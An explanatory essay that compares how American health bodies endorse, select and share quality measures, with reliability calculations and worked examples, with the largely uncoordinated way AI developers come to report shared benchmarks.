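# Criteria for choosing shared benchmarks and reporting them for several uses

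## What a shared measure is and who adopts one

A shared measure is a way of scoring quality or performance that several organisations agree to use in the same form. Health systems have long needed such measures because a hospital or doctor usually answers to several insurers and regulators, each of which could ask for different figures. Developers of artificial intelligence compare their models on sets of test tasks called benchmarks, and they face a similar question about which ones everybody should run and who decides. American health care has a formal procedure for settling this, while AI developers have so far relied on custom and competition.

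### Measures, benchmarks and programmes

A measure is a fully specified rule for turning observations into a score. "Hospitals should avoid readmissions" is an aim, which becomes a measure once someone specifies which patients and which returns to hospital count, and over how many days. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the US federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Quality Measures* (2024), a CMS guide for newcomers, describes a measure as having a denominator (the patients who count), a numerator (those among them with the result in question), a rationale and often some exclusions.

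Thirty-day readmission is a simple case. The National Quality Forum (NQF), which for years reviewed American health measures, circulated a specification of it in 2021. The denominator is Medicare patients aged 65 or older who stayed in a non-federal hospital. The numerator is those who came back as inpatients within 30 days for any cause, excluding specified planned returns. An adjustment allows for differences in how ill each hospital's patients were. The original version uses only billing claims, while a later "hybrid" version adds clinical data from electronic health records to the adjustment, so the two are strictly separate measures.

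The AI counterpart is a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer but other people cannot, even by searching the internet. A model's score is the share it gets right. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) gives the mix of subjects as 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The caution about versions applies here too, because two developers who give their models the same questions with different prompts or tools have not quite used the benchmark in the same form.

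A programme is any scheme that asks for results and acts on them, such as a payment scheme, a public report, a law or an AI developer's own safety policy. CMS publishes readmission rates through one programme, Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting. Its fact sheet *Hospital-Wide All-Cause Unplanned Readmission Measure (NQF #1789)* (2019) explains the measure's use in a second, BPCI Advanced, which holds providers to a target price for a whole episode of care. A third, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, adjusts what Medicare pays doctors. Its version of the measure assigns readmissions to clinicians and their groups, according to *2026 MIPS Measure #479*, a page by the reporting vendor MDinteractive. Whether this is still the same measure is debatable, because it counts the same event over the same 30 days but holds a different party responsible.

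Each measure also needs a steward, the organisation that owns it, keeps its specification current and takes responsibility for its errors. CMS is the steward of the readmission measure, which a team at Yale developed. GPQA Diamond has authors, but no rule obliges them or anyone else to act as its steward.

### Good enough, or the same for everyone?

Deciding whether a measure is good enough to use at all is different from deciding whether everyone should use the same one, but people often treat them as one decision.

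Endorsement is a formal finding by an independent body that a measure meets published criteria. It does not determine whether different organizations will use the same measure. NQF's *All-Cause Admissions and Readmissions, Spring 2018 Cycle*, a committee report, reported 49 endorsed measures of hospital admission and readmission. These covered different settings and conditions, so not all of them were alternatives to one another. Still, two competing insurers could have picked different sets of measures and both truthfully said that they used endorsed ones. A hospital working with both insurers would have had to report on all the measures they picked.

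The usual tool for the second decision is a core set, a small group of measures that several programmes agree to use. In 2015 CMS and AHIP, the trade association of American health insurers, set up the Core Quality Measures Collaborative (CQMC) to draw up such sets. CMS's *Core Measures* attributes this to complaints that clinicians had to report multiple measures to different payers whose requirements often did not match. The collaborative's work groups choose a list for each clinical field from endorsed measures and those already in use at CMS and the health plans. There are now ten lists, for fields such as cardiology, paediatrics and behavioural health. Payers have committed to using them "as soon as feasible", and commercial insurers introduce them as their contracts come up. This commitment is much weaker than a mandate, so a measure can be in a core set for some time before every payer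 that agreed to it asks for it. Since 2023 CMS has pursued the same goal within its own programmes through the Universal Foundation, which has one common list of measures for adults and another for children.

A programme may also adopt a measure that nobody has endorsed. CMS uses endorsed measures "to the extent feasible" but will consider others. Kim Rawlings, who leads the agency's review of measures proposed for Medicare programmes, described how this affects the review in *Get a Clue About Measure Reviews* (2024), a CMS public briefing. Her committees are supposed to ask whether a measure suits a particular programme. When a measure arrives without endorsement, the members turn to whether it is reliable and valid, and the discussion becomes more technical. They therefore tend to spend less time on whether the measure suits the programme.

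### The American pipeline

CMS divides the life of a measure into conceptualisation, specification, testing, implementation, and use and maintenance. The first three stages make up development. A developer looks for gaps and for existing measures, convenes a panel that includes patients and carers as well as experts, writes exact instructions for the calculation, and tests them on real data. The gap in the readmission case was that hospitals' published figures covered only particular conditions. Horwitz, Partovian and colleagues (2014) noted in *Development and use of an administrative claims measure for profiling hospital-wide performance* that these conditions accounted for less than a fifth of adult hospital stays. They built one measure for all conditions.

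Endorsement usually comes next, though a developer may apply for it at any time. A 2008 law requires the US health department to contract with a "consensus-based entity" for work on performance measures. NQF endorsed measures for many years, but since 2023 the contractor has been Battelle, a research organisation that does the work through a membership body, the Partnership for Quality Measurement. Battelle runs two six-month endorsement cycles a year. In each cycle, the developer submits its evidence and test results, members of the public comment, and an advisory group gives its views. A separate recommendation group then votes using five criteria (importance, feasibility, scientific acceptability, usability and equity, which was optional in 2024). An appeals period follows the vote.

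The committees turn away few of the measures they vote on. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2026) gives figures for two recent cycles, autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Developers and stewards submitted 92 measures, and the committees reviewed 59. They endorsed 21 outright and 33 with conditions, and refused or withdrew endorsement for the other five. Conditional endorsement was the most common result, so a measure labeled "endorsed" may still have conditions to meet.

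Organizations may still dispute a measure after it is endorsed. In 2012 a group of health systems, including Johns Hopkins and Cedars-Sinai, appealed NQF's endorsement of the hospital-wide readmission measure. Helen Burstin, then a senior vice president of NQF, sent the appeal and a reply from CMS and Yale to NQF's decision-making committee (Burstin, 2012, *Appeal of All Cause Hospital-Wide Unplanned Readmission Measure*). Six years later an NQF committee was considering an expanded specification of the same measure.

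Selection for a programme is a separate track with a fixed calendar. For most Medicare quality programmes it runs as follows.

1. Stewards and developers submit candidate measures to CMS between January and May.
2. CMS staff judge which candidates might fit a programme or fill a gap in it, and the agency publishes a list of measures under consideration by 1 December.
3. Battelle convenes three committees, for hospitals, for clinicians and for post-acute and long-term care. Each has about 60 members, among them patients, clinicians, facilities and insurers. The public comments as well.
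4. The committees send their recommendations to the health department by 1 February.
5. CMS proposes the measures it wants in a draft regulation, takes comments again and issues a final rule.

In the 2025 cycle the committees considered 24 measures for 17 programmes. The same agency can adopt measures without this review for the lists that states use for Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) and for the quality ratings of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces.

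The next step is reporting, for which the developer supplies an algorithm for calculating the measure, a plan for auditing the results and training for those who must report. How much work this makes for a hospital depends on the data. Readmissions are calculated from bills the hospital already sends to Medicare, whereas a measure based on paper records requires someone to read them.

The last stage, maintenance, has no end date. Developers check their measures at least once a year, watch the medical literature for findings that undermine them and look for unintended effects on care. Endorsed measures go back to the endorsement committee every five years. Measures already in a Medicare programme also go through an annual review of whether they should stay there, which covered 21 measures in six programmes in 2025. CMS requires only a simple majority to recommend keeping a measure, but broader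 agreement to recommend adding one, because each addition can create new work for the people who report. In its latest revision, CQMC (2026) updated nine core sets and removed measures that were outdated, redundant or out of use, or on which nearly everybody already scored well.

### How AI benchmarks come to be shared

AI has no equivalent of these stages. Researchers write a benchmark and put it online, usually with a paper. If a leading developer quotes a score on it when announcing a new model, readers can look for a score on the same benchmark in the next announcement, and rivals have a reason to report one. The benchmark becomes shared once enough developers report scores on it, even though nobody decided that it should be.

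A second route is for outside organisations to choose the tests, apply them to many companies' models under one set-up and publish a ranking or a combined index. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, is a well-known ranking of this sort. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, and when an institute gives the same tasks to several developers' models, those tasks become a shared measure, at least for the institute's own purposes. None of these bodies can oblige developers to advertise the same results. Governments also play little part in writing the benchmarks that developers choose to advertise. Baack and colleagues found that 0.4% of the benchmarks' authors had a government affiliation, against 43.9% from industry and 39.0% from universities.

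Those figures come from the fullest count so far of the benchmarks developers report in their announcements. Baack and colleagues read the press releases and blog posts for 139 models released in 2025 by eleven builders, seven American or European and four Chinese. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were reported by a single builder, including 89 (38.5%) that appeared in only one release. Another 13% were reported by two builders. By subtraction, about 7%, or some seventeen benchmarks, were reported by six or more.

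They ranked the benchmarks by multiplying the number of builders that used each one by the number of releases that mentioned it and taking the square root, so that a company with dozens of releases could not push its preferred benchmarks to the top on its own. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. (Their discussion calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted, which does not match their table.) Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the release announcements, and the tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%. Rankings also differed by region, with GPQA Diamond first among Western builders and eighth among Chinese ones.

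These numbers cover the results that developers advertise, not all the tests they run. The count leaves out model cards and technical reports, where developers publish longer lists of results, and a company may well have run GPQA Diamond without mentioning it in a blog post. The sample contains no benchmark of bias, harm or resistance to attack because developers mostly keep those results for model cards. The 63.2% share also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Someone comparing two particular models may find more benchmarks in common than this figure suggests. But buyers and journalists mostly read the announcements, which share few benchmarks.

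Baack and colleagues argue that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard instruments than as "flexible narrative devices", which companies use to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. Their best evidence is how companies label the benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" in one release to "cost-efficient intelligence" in another. Researchers wrote GPQA for experiments on how people might supervise systems whose answers they cannot easily check, and companies now cite it as a general measure of ability.

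The flexibility in labelling is well documented, but the motive is an inference, because nobody interviewed the people who chose the labels and some relabelling is defensible, since hard programming problems do call for reasoning. The developers' response to reported errors is harder to defend. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after the report. In the American health system, reviewers consider new evidence against a measure at its next maintenance review, or at an early one.

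## The criteria health bodies apply and how a measure is judged

American endorsement committees judge health measures against written criteria that follow an outline set by Congress. Under the 2008 law, the endorsing body must consider whether measures are evidence-based, reliable, valid, verifiable, relevant to better health, feasible to collect and report, and useful to caregivers in deciding how to act. *Secretarial Comments on the CBE's (Battelle Memorial Institute) 2024 Activities* (2025), a notice from the US health department, lists all the criteria, ending with whether measures are consistent across types of provider, "including hospitals and physicians". Only this last criterion bears directly on sharing measures, since the rest concern their quality.

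Congress left the contractor to turn this outline into tests. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Evaluation Criteria and Guidance for Evaluating Measures for Endorsement* (2021) details how NQF did this, two years before Battelle took over. To be considered, a measure had to be in the public domain, or its steward had to sign an agreement. Someone had to take responsibility for updating it at least every three years. The steward had to have tested it already and had to intend it both for holding providers to account and for helping them improve. GPQA Diamond has no official steward, so it would probably have failed these conditions even if its questions were good.

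### Five criteria, some of them must-pass

A measure that met the conditions went to a committee, which applied five criteria in a fixed order. Importance and scientific acceptability were "must-pass". If a measure failed either, the committee could not recommend it and did not consider the remaining criteria. Use was also must-pass for measures up for renewal. Battelle has kept most of the criteria's headings, as Anna Michie, who helps run its endorsement work, explained at CMS's 2024 briefing.

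| Criterion | What a steward had to show under NQF | Effect of failing under NQF | Battelle's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Evidence for the thing measured, and a gap in present performance | Review stopped | Importance, which also covers whether patients find the measure meaningful |
| Scientific acceptability | Reliable and valid results | Review stopped | Scientific acceptability |
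| Feasibility | Data that are to hand, or obtainable without undue burden | Weighed with the rest | Feasibility |
| Usability and use | Results that people use, with more benefit than harm | Lack of use could end endorsement at renewal | Use and usability |
| Related and competing measures | Matching specifications and superiority to rivals, or a good reason for the difference | Weighed last | No separate domain |
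| Equity | No separate criterion, though differences between groups of patients could count as a gap | None | Equity (optional) |

To judge a measure's scientific acceptability, NQF wanted clinical evidence for any exclusions as well as a reliability figure. For outcome measures, it also wanted an adjustment for patients' characteristics at the start of care, or a reason for not adjusting. Stewards had to examine how much data was missing and whether the missing cases biased the result. If a specification allowed more than one data source, they also had to show that the sources gave comparable results. This matters for a shared measure because two programmes that agree on a definition may still calculate it from different records.

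NQF considered a measure more feasible if it used data that staff already record while treating patients, such as blood pressure or medication orders. If the data were not yet electronic, the steward needed a credible plan to make them so. NQF also considered licence fees, since a measure may be expensive to use even if its description is free to read.

The use criterion required a measure's results to be applied in at least one accountability programme within three years of endorsement and published within six. The people measured had to receive their results, with help in interpreting them, and have a chance to object. The usability criterion required evidence that care was improving and that the benefits outweighed any unintended harm. NQF chose not to make usability must-pass because the data might not show an improvement that had really happened, and evidence of unintended harm was often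 unavailable. This reasoning is fair, but the decision meant that a measure could keep its endorsement for years without anyone showing that it had helped.

NQF compared a measure with other measures last. It called two measures "related" if they shared either a focus or a target population, and "competing" if they shared both. For example, measures of flu vaccination in hospitals and in nursing homes are related. The stewards of related measures were supposed to harmonise the specifications, down to details such as the age at which a patient stops counting as a child, or justify the differences. If two measures were competing, one had to be better than the other unless there was a case for keeping both.

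Of the five criteria, harmonisation does the most to promote shared measures, but it had the least force. A committee considered it only after a measure had met the other four, and could let two similar measures stand if there was a justification. Battelle's five domains do not include it. According to CMS's account of the process, Battelle may still suggest harmonisation during a review.

### What makes a measure important

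NQF counted a measure as important only if its steward showed both that good evidence supported it and that current performance left room to improve. This test was narrower than the ordinary sense of "important", which covers any measure about a serious subject, such as deaths from heart attacks.

The evidence a steward needed depended on what the measure recorded. An outcome measure records what happened to patients' health, such as whether they survived. Survival matters for its own sake, so the steward had only to show that providers could influence it. For deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, data showing that aspirin or prompt restoration of blood flow saves lives would be enough. Without such data, the steward could point to wide variation between providers, as long as the figures came from many of them and were free of systematic bias. If some hospitals do much better than others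 with similar patients, it is reasonable to infer that better results are possible, but the inference depends heavily on how similar the patients are.

A process measure records what staff did, and a structure measure records what an organisation has, such as the number of nursing hours. Neither is worth anything to a patient unless it leads to better health, so NQF asked for a systematic review of the studies connecting them. It applied the same rule to intermediate outcomes such as blood sugar in people with diabetes, where the concern is the kidney disease or amputation that may follow years later. Committees graded the studies on three things:

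- **Quantity.** Five or more studies earned a high rating, and two to four a moderate one.
- **Quality.** A high rating required randomised trials that bore directly on the thing measured, were large enough to give a precise estimate and had no serious flaws. Trials with indirect or imprecise evidence could earn a moderate rating, as could well-controlled observational studies that found a large effect.
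- **Consistency.** For a high rating, most of the studies had to agree on the direction of the effect and roughly on its size. A single study could never get one.

Care usually involves several steps, such as assessing a patient, choosing a treatment, giving it and checking the result. NQF told developers to measure the step with the strongest link to the outcome. Suppose that trials show a drug prevents strokes. Those trials directly support a measure of whether doctors prescribe the drug. A measure of whether doctors discuss stroke risk with their patients may well be easier to collect, but the trials did not test whether those discussions prevent strokes.

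The other half of the importance criterion was a performance gap. A steward could show that quality varied considerably between providers, that it was poor overall, or that some groups of patients received worse care than others. Any one of these was enough, so a measure on which every hospital did equally badly could still pass. If there were no data, NQF would accept an expert panel's systematic judgement that a problem existed.

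Developers use "gap" for both a performance gap and a gap in measurement, but the two are different. Horwitz and colleagues built a wider readmission measure because the published figures had narrow coverage, which was a gap in measurement. A committee would want to know whether hospitals had more readmissions than they should, and the narrow coverage did not show that.

NQF thought it might be right to keep measuring deaths and safety incidents even when they were rare, because nobody knows how low their rates can go. A process measure, by contrast, can reach nearly 100%, after which there is little left to gain.

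At renewal, the committee paid more attention to a measure's current performance than it had in the first review, and stewards had to supply up-to-date figures. If the steward attested that the evidence had not changed, the committee could accept its earlier verdict without a vote, unless the measure had originally passed by exception. This saved work, but it relied on the steward, the party with the most interest in renewal, to report that nothing had changed.

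The Canadian Rheumatology Association's *Ingredients for a High-Quality Measure* (2025) also starts with relevance and importance. It recommends looking for a real need, enough evidence, and moderate to high confidence in that evidence. It also recommends considering who set the priority, and that patients and providers should have had a say.

The definition of importance has changed over the years. Under an NQF guide from around 2011, it also depended on how well a measure addressed a national health goal. By 2021 the criterion consisted of evidence and gap, and the number of people at risk had become one consideration in judging the gap. Battelle asks whether patients find the measure meaningful, which NQF had asked only about measures based on patients' own reports. CMS's template for developers to rate their own measures also puts harmonisation under importance. Two bodies that both require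 a measure to be important can therefore disagree about whether a particular measure is.

NQF and Battelle differ more over what the evidence has to be about. Evidence that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack does not show that publishing hospitals' aspirin rates saves lives, since hospitals might respond only by recording aspirin more carefully. NQF's evidence test concerned whether the care being measured works. The effect of using the measure came under usability, a criterion that a measure could fail and still be endorsed. Michie described Battelle's importance domain as also requiring that the existence and use of the measure lead to a beneficial outcome. Battelle's *Endorsement & Maintenance* goes further and, in the language of drug regulation, calls an endorsed measure "safe and effective", meaning that its use should make good health outcomes more likely without making bad ones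 more likely.

This is the better question, but the committee can rarely answer it for a new measure, because nobody has used the measure yet. The committee has to reason from similar measures or from the developer's account of how providers will respond. It can get evidence from actual use only when the measure comes up for renewal.

### From ratings to a decision

Battelle's committees give each domain one of three ratings. "Met" means the measure does what the domain requires. "Not met but addressable" means it doesn't, but the developer could fix this with reasonable changes. "Not met" means no reasonable change would be enough. The voting members then discuss the measure and vote once on it as a whole.

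Endorsement needs the agreement of at least 75% of the committee members voting. With 20 people voting, 15 must be in favour, so six can block a measure. A committee can also vote by the same margin to refuse endorsement, but a measure with less than 75% support is not endorsed anyway. The rule favours caution and gives considerable power to a minority with a shared objection, such as clinicians who expect to do the extra recording.

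Conditional endorsement can resolve some of these disputes. The same 75% must agree that the measure meets the criteria, but they also set work for the developer to do before the next review, considering what is feasible in that time. If the work is not done by then, the committee may withdraw endorsement unless it accepts the developer's explanation. Battelle's middle rating probably helps explain why this result is so common, since developers can fix many faults.

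The weak point is the delay between reviews. A steward files a status report after three years and can ask to postpone the five-year review by up to a year. A committee can set a condition that brings the review forward. Otherwise, an insurer may base doctors' pay for several years on a measure whose reviewers had asked for further work. CMS does require stewards to report changes to a measure as they happen, and a change that affects its basic concept or logic leads to an early review.

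Battelle has also dropped two of NQF's intermediate categories. "Approved for trial use" let developers of electronic measures put them into use before supplying test results, without endorsement in the meantime. "Reserve status" retained a topped-out measure for occasional monitoring. Battelle now removes endorsement when there is no longer a meaningful gap in performance or when results have plateaued, meaning that providers' scores show no significant change over time. The plateau rule is harder to defend on grounds of importance, because scores that stay flat at 60% leave plenty of room for improvement. But flat scores do suggest that the measure is not leading to improvement, which counts against it on Battelle's test, though it would not have on NQF's evidence test.

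CMS's guidance still describes the equity domain as optional. Michie said in 2024 that Battelle expected to make it compulsory in 2025, once it knew what data developers could reasonably collect.

### How a gate changes the ranking

Instead of using must-pass criteria, a committee can score each measure on everything, weight the scores and add them up. The two methods can rank the same measures in opposite orders. In an invented example, two measures are candidates for one place in a programme. The first is the share of heart attack patients who receive aspirin on arrival, which hospitals already record and nearly all of them achieve. The second is how well patients say they can walk a year after a hip replacement. Results for the second vary widely, but somebody has to send out questionnaires and chase the replies. The committee marks each measure out of ten.

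| Criterion | Weight | Aspirin on arrival | Walking after hip replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 30% | 2 | 9 |
| Scientific acceptability | 30% | 9 | 7 |
| Feasibility | 20% | 10 | 3 |
| Usability and use | 20% | 9 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 7.1 | 6.2 |

The aspirin measure has a clearly higher weighted sum than the walking measure. But if importance and scientific acceptability are must-pass criteria, each with a minimum score of five, the aspirin measure drops out because hospitals have almost nothing left to improve, and the walking measure is chosen despite its lower total.

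The committee could instead have raised the weight on importance. If the other weights keep their proportions, the walking measure overtakes the aspirin measure once importance counts for more than about 38%. But this fixes only that comparison. At a weight of 40%, the aspirin measure still scores about 6.4, which beats a measure that scores five on everything. In a weighted sum, clean data that are easy to collect can always make up for some lack of importance. The mistake is likely to recur because measures that are easy to collect are often ones on which providers have long done well.

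Gates also have a defect, because the result depends on where the thresholds are set. CMS's self-rating template is strict, and a measure fails on importance unless evidence, performance gap, explicit logic and harmonisation are all rated high. If the evidence on the walking measure were only moderate, both candidates would fail and the programme would have no measure. A sensible compromise is to use gates for criteria where strengths elsewhere can't make up for a failure, and to compare the measures that pass on the remaining criteria. NQF did roughly this.

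### Choosing measures for a programme

NQF convened a separate panel, the Measure Applications Partnership (MAP), to advise the health department on measures for public reporting and payment. Battelle's three programme committees now do this job. MAP judged whole sets of measures and produced at least two versions of its criteria.

The early version, the National Quality Forum's *MAP “Working” Measure Selection Criteria*, has eight criteria, which members rated on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They covered:

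1. endorsement by NQF, or readiness for a quick review;
2. the six priorities of the government's National Quality Strategy, among them safety and affordability;
3. high-impact conditions, with a list of 20 for Medicare patients and 24 conditions and risks for children;
4. fit with the programme, and alignment with other programmes;
5. a mix of outcome, process, patient experience, cost and structure measures;
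6. coverage of a patient's whole course of care, across providers and over time;
7. differences in care between social groups;
8. parsimony, meaning the fewest measures and the least effort that will do the job.

Two of these criteria mentioned sharing. The heading of the fourth referred to alignment across programmes, but the three questions members answered under it covered only the programme in hand: its care settings, its population and whether it judged individual clinicians or larger bodies. The only question about sharing that members rated was under parsimony, and it was whether the set could be used "across multiple programs or applications". The accompanying guide explained that "applications" meant uses such as payment, public reporting and quality improvement. So MAP valued multiple use mainly for saving work. Members did not rate comparability between programmes, which was another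 benefit and perhaps a greater one.

A later version, the National Quality Forum's (NQF) *MAP Measure Selection Criteria*, reduced the list to seven and described them as general guidance, "not absolute rules". NQF dropped the separate criterion for high-impact conditions and used the strategy's three broad aims instead of its six priorities. It also renamed the last criterion "parsimony and alignment" and asked for "strong emphasis" on measures that several programmes could use.

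Most of NQF's other changes were meant to make each set of measures "fit for purpose", with different expectations for public reporting and payment. Measures for public reporting should be meaningful to consumers and purchasers, with an emphasis on outcomes that matter to patients. Payment schemes should use measures with a long record of practical use, and should link outcomes to costs. Members should avoid measures likely to do significant harm in a specific programme, a concern the early version had raised only in a note under endorsement. The revision also made endorsement a firmer requirement. A programme could use an unendorsed measure only if no endorsed one would meet a critical objective, and was supposed to drop any measure that lost its endorsement.

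The two emphases conflict. A measure that does no harm in a public report may lead hospitals to avoid difficult patients once money depends on it. The criteria on fit would exclude such a measure from the payment scheme, while the criterion on alignment would favour it because it is used elsewhere. NQF did not say which should prevail, noting only that members would often have to weigh competing priorities. For some Medicare payment programmes, the law partly settles the question by requiring a period of public reporting before a measure is used for payment.

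Rawlings described a shorter list for Battelle's programme committees, which consider whether a measure suits the programme's population and context, how it fits with the programme's other measures, and how soon benefits will appear. The list does not include use across several programmes. Members consider that in the annual review of measures already in force, after hospitals have built their reporting around them. In that review, members evaluate sets of measures across programmes and look for needless differences, such as two measures with slightly different age ranges.

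### Importance when the harm has not happened

Applying the importance criterion to AI raises difficulties even with familiar benchmarks. For AIME 2025, the school mathematics test, a steward can easily show a performance gap whenever models' scores differ. Providing the evidence is harder, because the steward would need studies showing that models with higher scores give their users better results in some activity that matters. A high place in a ranking is no substitute for those studies. If AIME is treated as a process or intermediate measure, the steward faces the same burden of evidence that NQF set for blood sugar.

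Benchmarks of catastrophic misuse are even harder to judge. One might consist of questions about handling dangerous pathogens, intended to show whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If no one has yet used a model to do this, no study can connect benchmark scores with people harmed, so the quantity of evidence on NQF's scale is zero.

Failing the benchmark on this basis alone would be a mistake, because no measure of an unprecedented harm could then be shared until the harm had occurred. Waiving the test altogether would also be a mistake. Anyone can imagine a harm and write questions about it, and developers could not tell which of a hundred such benchmarks deserved their time.

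NQF's advice about chains of steps could help here. Several links connect a model's answer to a weapon: the answer has to be correct, the user has to be able to follow it, the user has to get materials and carry out the work, and the result has to function. Researchers can study some of these links safely. They could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model and see whether that half did better. If a benchmark's scores predicted the volunteers' success, that would be evidence for the link that the developer can do most about. An expert panel could judge the links that nobody can test, as NQF allowed for performance gaps without data. The panel would have to publish its judgement for each link separately, so that readers could see which parts of the case were evidence and which were opinion.

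The performance gap criterion also needs different treatment if every model scores zero. When everyone succeeds on an ordinary process measure, the measure is no longer needed. NQF's exception for deaths and safety incidents would justify continuing to use the benchmark, but the comparison with hospitals is imperfect. Hospital deaths never stop, so a hospital that reports none for ten years gives reason for an audit. With an unprecedented harm, a score of zero may mean that the models are safe or that the questions are too crude to detect the danger. One check is to run the benchmark on a model that ought to do badly, such as a copy without its safeguards. If that model also scores zero, the benchmark can't show whether the others are safe.

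Developers cannot show here that a benchmark meets Battelle's stronger test, which is that using the measure should lead to better outcomes. If a developer restricts a model because of its score and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction prevented one. But the developer can show that the score changed a decision, for example by delaying a release. The safety half of the test is easier to apply and could rule out a benchmark, because publishing questions detailed enough to detect dangerous knowledge may spread some of that knowledge.

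A shared set could reasonably include a benchmark of this kind provisionally, on condition that its steward tests the weakest link by a fixed date. Models change so fast that five years would be far too long to wait. NQF's old trial-use category fits better than conditional endorsement because it let people use a measure while making clear that it was not yet endorsed.

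## Validity and reliability

The National Quality Forum's test of scientific acceptability required a measure to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Construct validity, or validity for short, is the degree to which a score reflects the quality or ability that people use it to measure. A measure can have either property without the other.

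Suppose an insurer scores doctors on how many of their diabetic patients have their blood sugar under control. Each doctor has hundreds of these patients, and mostly the same doctors rank highest every year, so the scores are reliable. But if the top doctors work in districts where patients can afford their medicines and take them regularly, the scores may reflect the patients more than the doctors. In RAND's tutorial *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), John Adams warns that high reliability doesn't rule this out. He suggests asking whether doctors fully control the result and whether the scores adjust for differences between their patients.

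A measure can be valid but unreliable. The rate of serious complications is a reasonable measure of a hospital's hip replacements, since patients care about complications and surgeons can do a good deal to prevent them. But at a hospital that does twelve hip replacements a year, a single complication changes the annual rate by about eight percentage points. The rate for any one year is therefore mostly luck, though an average over many years would be informative.

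### How much of a score is chance

To estimate reliability, statisticians split the variation in providers' scores into a part that comes from real differences and a part that comes from chance:

reliability = variance between providers ÷ (variance between providers + variance within a provider ÷ n)

The variance between providers measures how far apart their true scores are. The variance within a provider measures how much results differ between patients. Dividing it by the number of patients, n, accounts for chance differences averaging out over more patients. On a pass/fail measure with a pass rate of p, the variance within a provider is p(1 − p).

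If a group of hospitals has an average score of 80% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance between hospitals is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance within each is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. With 100 patients per hospital, chance adds 0.16 ÷ 100, or 0.0016, to the variance in scores, so reliability is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0016), or about 0.61. With 43 patients per hospital, chance adds 0.0037 and reliability falls to about 0.40, so more than half of the variation in scores is due to chance.

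Adams calculated what such figures mean for a programme that labels everyone who scores in the top quarter "high-performing". The table shows his results for the nearest level of reliability he gives, applied to the same group of hospitals.

| Patients per hospital | Standard error of a score | Reliability | Hospitals truly in the top quarter that miss the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.1 points | 0.40 | 44% |
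| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.61 | 34% |
| 150 | 3.3 points | 0.70 | 29% |
| 576 | 1.7 points | 0.90 | 16% |

Because the number of labels is fixed, each time a hospital wrongly misses one, another hospital wrongly receives it. At a reliability of 0.61, about a third of the labels go to the wrong hospitals. The programme could instead label only hospitals whose scores are statistically distinguishable from the average. This rule is suitable if labelling a mediocre hospital is considered a worse error than missing a good one. At a reliability of 0.60, it would wrongly label only about 1% of the hospitals in the quarter just below the average, but it would miss nearly two-thirds of the true top quarter.

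There is no agreed minimum for reliability. Adams cites a rule of thumb from psychological testing that sets the minimum at 0.9 for conclusions about individuals and 0.7 to 0.8 for groups. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios*, a comparison of doctors in five American cities, follows a federal health research agency in treating anything above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable. The hospitals with 100 patients would meet the agency's standard but not the one Adams cites.

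A measure's reliability depends on who is being compared. If the true scores of the hospitals with 43 patients had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, reliability would be 0.73. When a measure is topped out, reliability can be low even though each score is precise. For example, if hospitals average 95%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and each has 400 patients, the standard error is only about 1 point, but reliability is 0.46 because the true scores differ so little.

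A measure that worked for one programme may not be reliable when a second programme adopts it. Nieser and Sox-Harris, in *Differentiating quality of care across health care providers*, tested two measures that CMS uses in a hospital payment programme on Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Reliability ranged from 0 to 0.23 for complications after hip and knee replacement, and from 0.10 to 0.22 for deaths after a heart attack. Both measures were endorsed for use in CMS programmes, but neither could reliably distinguish one veterans' hospital from another.

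The reliability estimate also depends on the method used to calculate it. In *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, Nieser and Harris (2024) applied 14 methods to the same veterans' data. One measure was the share of patients at high risk of suicide who had a documented safety plan. For this measure, the methods gave estimates from 0.78 to 0.88 using data from 141 medical centres. With only a fifth of the patients, a median of 23 per centre, the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. Nieser and Harris prefer to split each centre's patients at random into two halves, compare the halves, and repeat this many times, because this method makes few assumptions about the data. Programmes that agree on a minimum reliability of 0.6 therefore also need to agree on a method, or a steward could choose whichever one gives a passing result.

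### When two vetting bodies disagree

Validity has no comparable formula, so reviewers have to use their judgement. *Time out* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, 2018) reports a review by the American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for specialists in internal medicine. ACP's committee assessed 86 measures that Medicare was already using and that applied to general internal medicine outside hospital. It rated 32 (37%) as valid, 30 (35%) as not valid and 24 (28%) as of uncertain validity.

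The committee judged that 19 of the 30 rejected measures had too little evidence to support them. Healthcare Innovation's *ACP Study* (2018) describes one that required doctors to screen every patient aged 65 or over for maltreatment and to record a follow-up plan. ACP agreed that abuse of older people is a serious problem. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, which reviews the evidence on screening, had not found enough evidence to justify screening everyone. Other measures had poorly specified exclusions, so a doctor could receive a lower score for withholding a treatment from patients it would not help.

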